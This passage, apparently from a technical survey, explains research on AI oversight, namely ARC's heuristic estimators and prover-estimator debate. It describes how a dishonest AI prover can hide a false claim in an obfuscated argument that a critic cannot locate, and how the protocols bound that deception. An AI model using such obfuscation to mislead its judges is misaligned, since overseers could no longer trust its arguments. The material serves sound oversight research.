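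Combining two of them is much harder. Suppose each covers 243 pairings and they have $k$ in common. Regression gives each a weight of $243/(243+k)$, which is 1 if they share no pairings and falls to 1/2 if they share all of them. Anyone who can find the right weights can therefore work out $k$.

Christiano and colleagues prove that finding the overlap is #P-hard in general, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists even for deciding. The proof starts with a logical formula and builds two compact sets of pairings. One has a pairing for each way of making the formula's variables true or false, and the other has the pairings that satisfy every clause. The number of pairings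 in both sets equals the number of ways to make the formula true.

So computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even with only two predictors on the list. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that more complicated ways of combining the two can't achieve exact accuracy efficiently either.

The theorem applies only to exact accuracy, however, whereas OI and multicalibration always allow a tolerance. Christiano and colleagues also study a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

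$$\big(E[(Y - f)X]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, E[X^2]\, E[f^2]$$

An estimate of the overlap is enough for this. One can draw random pairings from one set and check how often they belong to the other. About 10,000 draws give the shared fraction to within about a percentage point, however large the sets are. With high probability, regression with these estimates produces an estimator that is approximately accurate for every predictor on the list and for itself.

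This method becomes slow when two predictors are nearly the same. If two equally large sets share a fraction $r$ of their pairings, the bound on the number of draws grows as $1/(1-r)^4$, so a 99% overlap makes the bound 100 million times larger than with no overlap. Christiano and colleagues think another form of regression would avoid the slowdown but might lose self-accuracy. They want self-accuracy because the tolerance grows with the size of $f$, so a very noisy estimator could otherwise pass. They leave open whether a fast method exists for every list.

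An evaluator of programs is in an easier position because its predictions, outcomes and tests all lie between 0 and 1, which lets an auditor estimate the average error for any one test from a moderate number of recorded cases. The quantities in this case study can be enormous on rare draws. For example, the square of a product of 20 independent standard normal variables has mean 1 but variance of about 3.5 billion, so a simple average over random draws is too noisy to be useful. The hardness result is therefore a reason to give up exact accuracy, but not a reason to reject the tolerances used in outcome indistinguishability.

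### The permanent of a matrix

The second case study raises a problem that a tolerance doesn't solve. The permanent of a square table of numbers, or matrix, is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$. Computing permanents is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1.

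Christiano and colleagues consider three simple estimates for an $n \times n$ matrix:

- The row estimate ignores the rule that the entries must come from different columns. It multiplies the row sums together and scales the result by $n!/n^n$, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 7 = 10.5$ in the example.
- The column estimate does the same with column sums, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 6 = 12$.
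- The matrix estimate ignores both rules and uses only the average entry, which gives $2 \times 2.5^2 = 12.5$.

They draw each entry independently from a standard normal distribution and combine the estimates by regression. The right weights are easy to calculate in this case. For $3 \times 3$ matrices, they are about 0.87 for the row estimate, 0.87 for the column estimate and −0.30 for the matrix estimate. The combination is exactly accurate on average, for all three predictors, and for itself.

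But the regression can give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. Take a $3 \times 3$ matrix with a 10 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Its row and column estimates are 0 and its matrix estimate is about 8.2, so the regression gives about −2.5, but the true permanent is 0.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to use the fact that a matrix has no negative entries, but they know of no natural way to do this without losing accuracy. One could return a fixed positive number for every such matrix and adjust the regression elsewhere. This might satisfy every accuracy condition, but it would ignore the information in the three estimates about those matrices.

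A more natural way to combine the estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. This starts from the matrix estimate and corrects it first for the rule about rows, then for the rule about columns. In the $2 \times 2$ example it gives $10.5 \times 12 / 12.5 = 10.08$, very close to the true 10, and it is never negative for a matrix without negative entries. But it isn't self-accurate or right on average, even over matrices of 0s and 1s, and it is undefined when the entries sum to zero. So the accuracy conditions exclude the best-motivated estimator but may allow the contrived one.

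A longer list of predictors wouldn't fix this. Adding a predictor that is 1 for matrices without negative entries and 0 for the rest would make the average estimate over the nonnegative matrices correct, but individual estimates could still be negative. Accuracy conditions constrain only averages, so no list of them can guarantee that a property holds for every matrix.

### Rejecting the objective approach

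Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for their original two properties. Exact accuracy seems impossible to achieve even in simple settings, they have no approximate method that always works, and accuracy fits badly with estimates that multiply corrections together. They think the greatest limitation may be the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. Nothing about a particular matrix shows that its entries came from a normal distribution. A different distribution would change the regression's weights and therefore its estimate for the same matrix, whereas Christiano and colleagues want estimates that depend only on the arguments.

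This last objection is weaker against OI when the cases come from Nature, because Nature then determines the distribution. For example, an evaluator of submitted programs can be judged on the programs that people submit.

ARC also has no definition to replace accuracy. Christiano and colleagues would like the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates, and estimates to respect any proved bounds. For logic circuits, a known algorithm does both, but its estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no useful information. They say they have no satisfactory formal version of unpredictable errors. They also don't know what an estimator should do with cherry-picked arguments, such as one that calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. An auditor can check accuracy against a stated list of predictors, but can't yet check whether an estimator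 is reasonable in ARC's sense.

### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC has since adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says the group previously had no particular benchmark for its progress. ARC now tries to estimate a neural network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. It is most interested in rare, catastrophic outputs. An output that occurs once in a billion runs takes about a billion runs to observe.

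The estimator may receive an explanation of the network's structure. In ARC's first version of the goal, that explanation could have contained the answer, so the current version averages the squared error over many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC has returned to judging estimates by their average error over a distribution, but it compares that error with the error from sampling and doesn't use a list of predictors.

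The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose that a network takes $n$ bits as input, that a rough argument puts its average output at 0, and that it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate should be $100/2^n$, unless there is an argument for why the network would also output 1 on the other inputs.

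ARC's main result so far concerns networks with random weights, before any training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate approximate statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. They prove that sampling takes longer than their method by a factor of the network's width to reach the same error, if the network has fixed depth and polynomial activation functions and the error is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling needed. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that these algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

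According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, matching sampling on the permanent of a random matrix is trivial when each entry is randomly 1 or −1, because the terms of the sum are then uncorrelated. But ARC's method still does worse than sampling when the entries are randomly 0 or 1.

Trained networks are the larger gap, because training creates structure that the current algorithms don't track. One of ARC's researchers, speaking for himself in a 2026 account of the programme, writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that work on detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold. Christiano and colleagues had proposed this as one of the uses for heuristic estimators.

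## The claim that an evaluator can match any given optimizer in a debate

An evaluator that faces one known opponent may only have to pass the tests that this opponent can compute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, apply this idea to a contest between two AI systems. The prover, the optimizer here, argues for an answer and tries to earn as much reward as it can. The estimator, the evaluator, assigns probabilities to the prover's claims. They prove that for any given prover there is an estimator that stops it from gaining reward by giving false answers. In their analysis, this estimator is larger than the prover, but not vastly larger.

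### Obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. One system defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims. A second system, the critic, picks a claim that it thinks is false, and the first system splits that one too. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human judge to check. In a debate about a large change to a program, for example, the judge might only have to look up which version of a software library the company uses.

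This works only if the critic can find the false claim. In 2020 Beth Barnes described "obfuscated arguments", in which the critic can't find it. These arguments had come up in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use factoring to illustrate the problem. Let $x$ be the product of two large random primes. A fast procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that $x$ isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that $x$ is prime. The prover divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of $x$, exactly one of which is a factor, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both sides know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. The critic has a one in ten chance of guessing the false claim, and the prover then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones.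 If $x$ has 600 digits, this can go on for about 300 rounds, so the critic's chance of reaching the factor is roughly 1 in $10^{300}$.

### The rules

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator assigns each claim a probability of being true, and the prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong. Neither has to find the flaw. Let $q$ be the number of subclaims in each split, $d$ the number of rounds of splitting, and $\rho$ a number, explained below, that controls how fast the stakes grow.

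1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability $p$ that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$.
2. The prover declares the estimator's latest probability too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
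3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible pattern of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one pattern and applies the rule, which makes the claim true ($m = 1$) or false ($m = 0$).
4. The prover earns $s\,(m - p)/\rho^{k}$, where $s$ is 1 if it declared $p$ too low, −1 if it declared $p$ too high and 0 otherwise. The number $k$ is $d$ in the first round and falls by one each round, so the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$.
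5. The prover picks one subclaim, $p$ becomes the estimator's probability for that subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When $k$ reaches 0, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover earns $s\,(m - p)$, where $m$ is now the judge's answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Until the last step, the prover gains only by correctly predicting the direction in which the estimator's new probabilities will contradict its old one.

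### One false claim at an unknown place

In the factoring example, the estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives "$x$ is prime" a probability of 0, so the prover earns nothing in step 1. When the prover claims, for each of the ten ranges, that it contains no factor, the estimator assigns equal probability to the ten cases in which exactly one claim is false. Every pattern the protocol draws then contains one false claim, so the result is always "not prime", which agrees with the estimator's earlier probability of 0.

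Taken alone, each claim has a probability of 0.9. The prover now has to pick one and declare 0.9 too low or too high. If it can't tell which range contains the factor, its pick will be a true claim 90% of the time. Measured against the truth, declaring 0.9 too low gains 0.1 in those cases and loses 0.9 in the rest:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The prover also gains zero on average if it declares the estimate too high. If it splits the range again, the estimator gives each smaller range a probability of 0.99 and the same calculation applies, so the prover still gains nothing on average from a flaw it can't find.

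The estimator has to describe all ten claims jointly. If it gave ten separate probabilities of 0.9 and treated the claims as independent, all ten would be true in about 35% of draws. The prover could then declare the initial 0 too low and collect 0.35 times the stake.

A prover that could recognise the false claim would pick it, declare 0.9 too high and gain 0.9. To prevent this, the estimator runs the prover's program on the ten claims and lowers its probability for any claim the program can detect as false.

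### How the estimator keeps up

Let $V$ be the prover's total reward, $n$ the length of a question in bits and $\eta$ a small tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover $A$ there is an estimator of size

$$O\!\left(q \cdot 2^{3q} \cdot n \cdot d^2/\eta^2\right)$$

that may query $A$ at each gate and that keeps the prover's average reward to

$$E[V] \le \frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

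This is the soundness theorem. Apart from $\eta$, the prover can earn only the reward from step 1, and only as often as its answer is right, however it obscures its argument.

The proof uses outcome indistinguishability (OI). An outcome is a whole pattern of $q$ answers, and the distinguishers are small circuits that consult the prover. Picking a subclaim and naming a direction is one such test. If the prover gained from this on average, it would distinguish the real answers from ones drawn from the estimator's distribution. When no test has an advantage above $\delta$, the prover gains at most $2\delta$ per round, with one $\delta$ from the consistency check and another from its choice of subclaim. Setting $\delta = \eta/(2d+1)$ keeps the total within $\eta$.

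To construct the estimator, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the audit-and-update method described earlier to all $2^q$ patterns at once. Each update shifts probability towards the patterns that a successful test associates with real answers. The update rule is online gradient descent, a no-regret rule, and the loss at each step is the current test's advantage. If the method is still finding tests with an advantage of at least $\delta$ after $T$ steps, the rule's guarantee implies that

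$$\delta \;\le\; \text{average loss over } T \text{ steps} \;\le\; 3\sqrt{2^q/T}$$

So the method stops within $9 \cdot 2^q/\delta^2$ steps. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is 3,600 steps with two subclaims and about 920,000 with ten. Each step evaluates a test on all $2^q$ patterns, which is why the number of subclaims has to stay small and constant.

Nobody could run this procedure on a hard question, because every step compares the estimator with the true answers. The procedure proves only that a suitable estimator exists. In practice, a developer would have to find one by training.

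### Honest provers and stable arguments

A limit on the prover's reward is useful only if an honest prover can reach it. To reach it, the prover must know the answers to its own subclaims and make a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. This must hold for every $\epsilon$ and however the errors are correlated.

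Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the majority changes only when at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, turn out to be wrong. Spreading these errors evenly over the favourable studies makes each one wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion wrong with certainty, so $\rho = 4$. (The preprint of 2025 defined stability through conditional probabilities, which take earlier subclaims as given, and this made its main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error. The version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.)

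A small example shows why stability protects an honest prover. Suppose six of nine studies are favourable. At least two of the six have to be wrong to change the majority, so $\rho = 3$. With one round of splitting, the stakes are 1/9 in step 1, 1/3 for the consistency check and 1 before the judge. Suppose the prover truthfully answers that most studies favour the drug, and the estimator gives this a probability of 0. That denies the prover its 1/9, and the prover declares the 0 too low. If the estimator then describes the studies honestly, it contradicts itself and loses 1/3. To stay consistent, it has to pretend that a random two of the six are unfavourable, which gives each of the six a probability of 2/3 of being favourable. The prover picks one of them, the judge confirms that it is favourable, and the estimator loses $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. Either way, the estimator loses more than the 1/9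 it saved by lying.

The completeness theorem generalises this. Suppose the prover knows the answers to all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, and the argument is $\rho$-stable on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of them. Then on all but a fraction $2\gamma$ of questions, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator of any size.

Together, the two theorems make honesty the prover's best strategy. A prover that is wrong on a fraction of questions loses that fraction of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in payoff, and with a good estimator it can recover at most $\eta$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set $\eta = \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error they will tolerate. They conclude that if the two conditions for completeness almost always hold, a prover that plays nearly optimally answers more than $1 - 5\epsilon$ of questions correctly.

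### The estimator has to move second

The soundness theorem guarantees an estimator for each prover, but the same estimator may not work against every prover. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so the prover has to be fixed first. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other responds.

Suppose a company trains an estimator against its current prover, then freezes the estimator and keeps training the prover. If the prover learns to recognise some of the false ranges in the factoring example, it can exploit the estimator's 0.9, and the theorem no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against an estimator that has adapted to it.

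The two systems also have to be similar. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the original protocol, a reader asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that both should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is stronger or very different, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. This is a serious limitation when the optimizer is stronger than the evaluator. The theorem shows that an evaluator can match an optimizer whose program it can run, given more computation than the optimizer uses.

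The extra computation can be large. With $\eta = \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, the bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of $\rho^{2(d+1)}$. For nine subclaims, $\rho = 3$, five rounds, questions of 1,000 bits and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about $10^{21}$ gates, ignoring constants. The complete argument would have only $9^5 = 59{,}049$ final claims to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their method saves work on long arguments when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$. By this formula, saving work requires $\rho^2 < q$, but the factor of $2^{3q}$ grows quickly with $q$. These are upper bounds, though, and a smaller estimator might do as well.

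The guarantee is also an average over a fixed distribution of questions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the prover may be wrong on up to 5% of them, and the theorem allows these to be the questions that matter most. A later section covers this problem.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Many good arguments aren't stable. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, all correct, and the conclusion fails if any step fails. An estimator can give the conclusion a probability of 0 and pretend that one step, chosen at random, is wrong. Each step then has a 0.95 probability of being correct. If the prover picks a step and the judge confirms it, the prover earns 0.05. An honest estimator would have let it earn 1/9 at the stakes used for the nine studies.

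The estimator's reply has the same form here as in the factoring example, where there really was a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones and errs on the side of rejecting both. Setting $\rho = 20$ would restore the honest prover's advantage, but the advantage would be only about $1/20^d$, so training would need as many debates as there are steps to check.

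Barnes raised this in the comments on the 2025 post, where she praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, because it didn't solve her original examples. The problem she had posed was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and one can always be safe without solving it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She suggested looking for a protocol that tests whether the debaters could have found a flaw if there had been one. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody can tell by looking whether a range of numbers contains a factor of $x$.

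Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims either are mathematical, in which case a computer can check a formal proof, or rest on many pieces of evidence that don't all have to be right.

### A protocol that doesn't need to match the prover

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which shares four of the earlier paper's six authors, handles the same class of stable arguments without OI. The prover has to state which subclaims are true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the argument isn't $\rho$-stable, the prover loses at once. If it is, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities given by the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

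Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support some conclusion, when no majority does. At most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and a critic who picks one of the 66 at random finds a false one more than a quarter of the time. If the prover claimed only 50 of the 99, a single false claim could eliminate the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. The prover loses such a debate because its argument depends too heavily on each claim being true.

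Over $d$ rounds, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 repetitions would expose the prover more than 99% of the time. An argument that splits into 99 subclaims in each of the five rounds would have about 9.5 billion final claims.

This critic only has to understand the structure of the argument. It doesn't need to know the prover's program or have comparable computing power. The guarantee holds on every question rather than on average, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues describe the earlier guarantee, where the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's, as technically much weaker. The new result shows that an average-case analysis isn't necessary, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written in July that they believed it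 was. The result also weakens the case for building an evaluator to match a particular optimizer, at least for stable arguments, because random checks achieve more with a simpler critic.

Neither protocol can verify unstable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if the only way to use human judgement is to ask the judge questions, then $m$ questions give an advantage of at most $m/\rho^d$ in telling a true conclusion from a false one. When all $q$ subclaims have to hold, $\rho = q$, and the judge would have to check a constant fraction of all $q^d$ final claims. Both protocols therefore reject the 20-step proof because of this limit, not because of a design flaw. A better protocol would need another source of information, such as the debaters' own ability to recognise a bad step, which is close to what Barnes suggested.

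### Evidence that shares a flaw

Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that debate can't yet handle correlated evidence. In their example, a company uses AI systems to research whether its next model is safe. Ten papers might each conclude that the model is safe while relying on the same theory of how such models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident. The researchers argued that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain subclaims that may be wrong for the same reason.

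Suppose nine studies all favour a drug and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If all nine depend on one laboratory method and are right or wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. In the worst case, the majority is wrong 18% of the time, because errors occur only in random groups of five.

The corrected protocol partly addresses the criticism. The estimator assigns a probability to every pattern of answers, so it can represent the possibility that the nine studies are either all right or all wrong. Stability must also hold for every kind of correlation. For the nine studies, $\rho$ is 9/5, and $9/5 \times 10\% = 18\%$, which is exactly the worst case.

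But someone still has to notice that the studies share a method. If the prover can't detect this, it can't exploit an estimator that ignores it, and training won't correct the estimator. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell whether they are independent. The parties must also agree on a rule for combining the subclaims, and it is often unclear how strongly an experiment on one model bears on the safety of another. The estimator also can't process hundreds of papers at once, since there are about $10^{90}$ ways to label 300 papers true or false. The prover would have to arrange them in small groups and justify the grouping.

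The judge may also share the flaw. The theorems treat the judge's answers as the truth, so they offer no protection against a bias that all judges have. Irving agreed in the 2025 discussion that systematic bias could undermine the method and called it a big issue. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that even occasional errors can do disproportionate damage. They study debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from yes-or-no verdicts. For any constant $D$ above 1, they construct a problem that a learner can learn with $D$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in $k$ rounds, every learner makes at least on the order of $Dk$ mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from $k$ corrupted ones, the number of mistakes can stay close to $k$ over a long run.

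### Attempts to train the two sides

Lechner and colleagues also criticise earlier theory for ignoring how debaters learn. A winning honest strategy is of little use if training can't find it. They give cases where two opposing debaters never learn the right answers but two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full experiment with prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama language models from Meta, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. A stronger commercial model served as the judge. They trained the estimator in every iteration to predict the judge's verdicts on subclaims, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

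Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better in this respect. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it was given the passage.

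Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't settle that, because the models were very small by 2026 standards and could barely produce coherent arguments. They don't think the result refutes the protocol. The debates were too shallow for obfuscated arguments to arise, and the experiment didn't test for them. Training hardly changed the 1-billion-parameter prover's behaviour, so its estimator never faced an optimizer that was getting better at exploiting it.

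## How large the evaluator must be to withstand larger tests

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator that matches a given prover is larger than the prover. Size also matters for the proposal to enlarge the class of tests until it includes whatever an optimizer can compute. If the tests grow from a thousand gates to a million, the evaluator has to grow too, and views first differ on how much. The favourable view relies on the $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ bound, which keeps the evaluator at a fixed multiple of the tests' size. That bound no longer holds once tests can query the evaluator. However, a recent theorem shows that an evaluator can sometimes withstand tests far larger than itself.

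### The regularity lemma

The favourable bound is older than outcome indistinguishability (OI). Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a general version in 2009, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*. Let $g$ be any function that gives each $d$-bit case a number between 0 and 1. For every size $s$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a function $h$, called a simulator, such that no test of size $s$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ in distinguishing outcomes drawn from $h$ from outcomes drawn from $g$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the simulator needs only $O(s)$ gates, however complicated $g$ is.

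If $g$ is Nature's $p^*$, the simulator is a predictor that satisfies no-access OI. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that multiaccuracy is equivalent to the condition in the 2009 paper, so fairness researchers had arrived at an idea that complexity theorists already had.

The theorem is known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after a result about networks that Endre Szemerédi published in 1975. He showed that one can divide the members of any large network into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random. The number of groups can be enormous, but it depends only on the accuracy required, not on the network's size. Someone who knows only the groups and the density of links between them can estimate how many links run between any two large sets of members. The simulator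 similarly summarizes a complicated function well enough for every small test.

Like the predictor the audit-and-update algorithm builds, the simulator is a starting guess plus small multiples of some of the tests. It contains tests it has to fool, so it is larger than they are.

### A predictor with a fixed budget

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) describes three arguments that seem to rule out a simulator smaller than the tests, however it is constructed. Two are from the 2009 paper and one is from Chen, Chung and Liao (2018).

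One of the 2009 arguments works by counting. Suppose that each case has 100 bits and a predictor may use at most a million gates. Describing a gate's two inputs takes about 40 bits, so there are roughly $2^{40{,}000{,}000}$ possible predictors. Now suppose that Nature fixes the outcome of each of the $2^{100}$ cases by flipping a coin. Any one predictor's simulated outcomes will almost certainly match Nature's on almost exactly half of the cases. The chance of a noticeably better match is so small that it remains negligible even when multiplied by the number of predictors. So for almost every way the coins can land, no predictor with at most a million gates matches Nature on noticeably more than half of the cases.

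This doesn't show that a moderately larger test could detect the predictor's errors, because a circuit that stores $2^{100}$ coin flips is far too large to build. Trevisan and colleagues therefore draw Nature's function from a family in which any $K$ outcomes behave like independent coin flips, where $K$ is somewhat larger than the number of gates in the predictor. That is enough randomness for the counting argument to work, and a circuit can now compute Nature's function with about $d$ times as many gates as the predictor, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, that is on the order of 100 million gates.

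A test that contains this circuit can accept exactly when the outcome matches the circuit's output. It then accepts every real outcome but only about half of the simulated ones, so its advantage is about 1/2. So nobody can guarantee that every Nature has a million-gate predictor that fools tests with, say, ten billion gates.

Chen, Chung and Liao showed that a simulator that uses the tests only by running them must make on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this suggests that a predictor with a million gates can fool only tests of up to about 10,000 gates.

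### Tests that query the predictor

Dwork and colleagues show that the audit-and-update algorithm still works for tests with oracle access to the predictor. In each round, the tests query the current version, so the algorithm can run them before the predictor is finished. Each update still brings the predictor closer to $p^*$, so the limit on the number of updates is unchanged, at 25 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

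The size of the predictor does change. Each update runs the successful test twice. If the test makes $q$ queries, the new predictor has to answer $2q$ queries about other cases. It needs a separate copy of the old predictor for each answer, plus one more for the old prediction on the case itself. The old predictor already contains $2q+1$ copies of the version before it, which contains $2q+1$ copies of an even earlier one. If $s_t$ is the size after $t$ updates and $s$ is the size of the tests, then

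$$s_{t+1} \le 3s + (2q+1)\,s_t$$

If the tests have 1,000 gates and make ten queries each, the predictor has about 3,000 gates after one update, 66,000 after two and 1.4 million after three. After 25 updates it has about $10^{35}$, compared with 75,000 when the tests receive only the prediction on the sampled case. Storing one copy of each version and running it repeatedly would save space but not time, because the number of runs grows as fast as the gate count. In general, Dwork and colleagues obtain a predictor of size $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$.

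### Tests that read the code

With code access, the tests grow with the predictor. Suppose a test may have up to $(d+\ell)^k$ gates, where $\ell$ is the length of the predictor's code and $k$ is a constant. Each update now raises the predictor's size to a power instead of multiplying it. For example, if each update squares the size, a predictor with 1,000 gates grows to $10^6$, then $10^{12}$, then $10^{24}$. After 25 updates, the number of gates has about 100 million digits. The general bound is

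$$d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$$

The exponential growth appears when tests are large enough to run the predictor on other cases, not whenever they can read its code. Dwork and colleagues also consider tests too small to run the whole program. If the part of a test that handles the code grows only as the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^4)$ is enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 times the bound for sample access, ignoring constants.

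None of these bounds depends on how complicated Nature is. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed and the tests have polynomial size, the predictor has polynomial size too, even when the tests have code access. But the exponent can be so large that the polynomial bound has little practical value.

### Cheap tests that force an expensive predictor

Dwork and colleagues give evidence that the predictor must sometimes be very large, even if a better construction could avoid the copies. Their argument relies on the fact that a predictor that answers queries also does computations for whoever tests it.

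The main example is counting cliques, which are groups of people in a network who all know one another. The number of steps needed to count the cliques of size $r$ in a network of $n$ people seems to grow like $n$ to a power proportional to $r$, so counting gets much harder as $r$ increases.

Counting cliques of size $r$ is easier for someone who can ask for counts of cliques of size $r-1$. For each person, they ask how many cliques of size $r-1$ there are among that person's acquaintances. Each of these forms a clique of size $r$ together with the person. The sum of the $n$ answers counts every clique of size $r$ once for each of its $r$ members, so dividing by $r$ gives the right number. For example, if four people all know one another, each person's three acquaintances form three pairs, so there are $4 \times 3 / 3 = 4$ cliques of size three.

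The tests form a chain:

1. Nature divides the cases equally into $m$ families. The outcome depends on the number of cliques of size three in the first family, of size four in the second, and so on.
2. The first test accepts if the case is in the first family and the outcome is right. It counts the cliques of size three itself. To pass, the predictor has to be right about nearly all networks in that family.
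3. The second test does the same for the second family, but it doesn't count the cliques of size four directly. It asks the predictor about cliques of size three among each person's acquaintances and combines the answers.
4. Each later test uses the predictor's answers about one family to check the next.

Each test takes about $n^3$ steps and makes about $n$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. But a predictor that passes all of them must be able to count the largest cliques, which no single test could do.

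A count isn't a yes-or-no outcome, so each case also includes a random selection of positions in the count's binary form. The outcome is yes if an odd number of the digits in those positions are 1. A test can recover any digit by making two queries whose selections differ only in whether they include that digit's position, because the correct answers differ exactly when the digit is 1. It repeats this with several random selections in case some answers are wrong.

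The predictor's errors are a more serious problem. The first test accepts $1/m$ of real outcomes. With $\varepsilon = 1/(100m)$, it must accept at least $0.99/m$ of simulated ones, so at most 1% of the simulated outcomes in the first family are wrong. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 then gives the right answer for at least 98% of the networks in that family. But the networks that the second test queries could all be among the other 2%.

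Goldreich and Rothblum (2018) deal with this by replacing a question about any network with a few questions about random-looking networks. If the answers are right for most such networks, the method gives the correct count with probability at least 2/3, and repeating it makes an error very unlikely. Nature draws its cases from these random-looking networks, so the predictor must do well on them. The second test is then right at least 99% of the time, which forces the predictor to be right on at least 94% of the second family. The same 94% is enough for the next step, so errors don't build up along the chain.

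### What the hardness results assume

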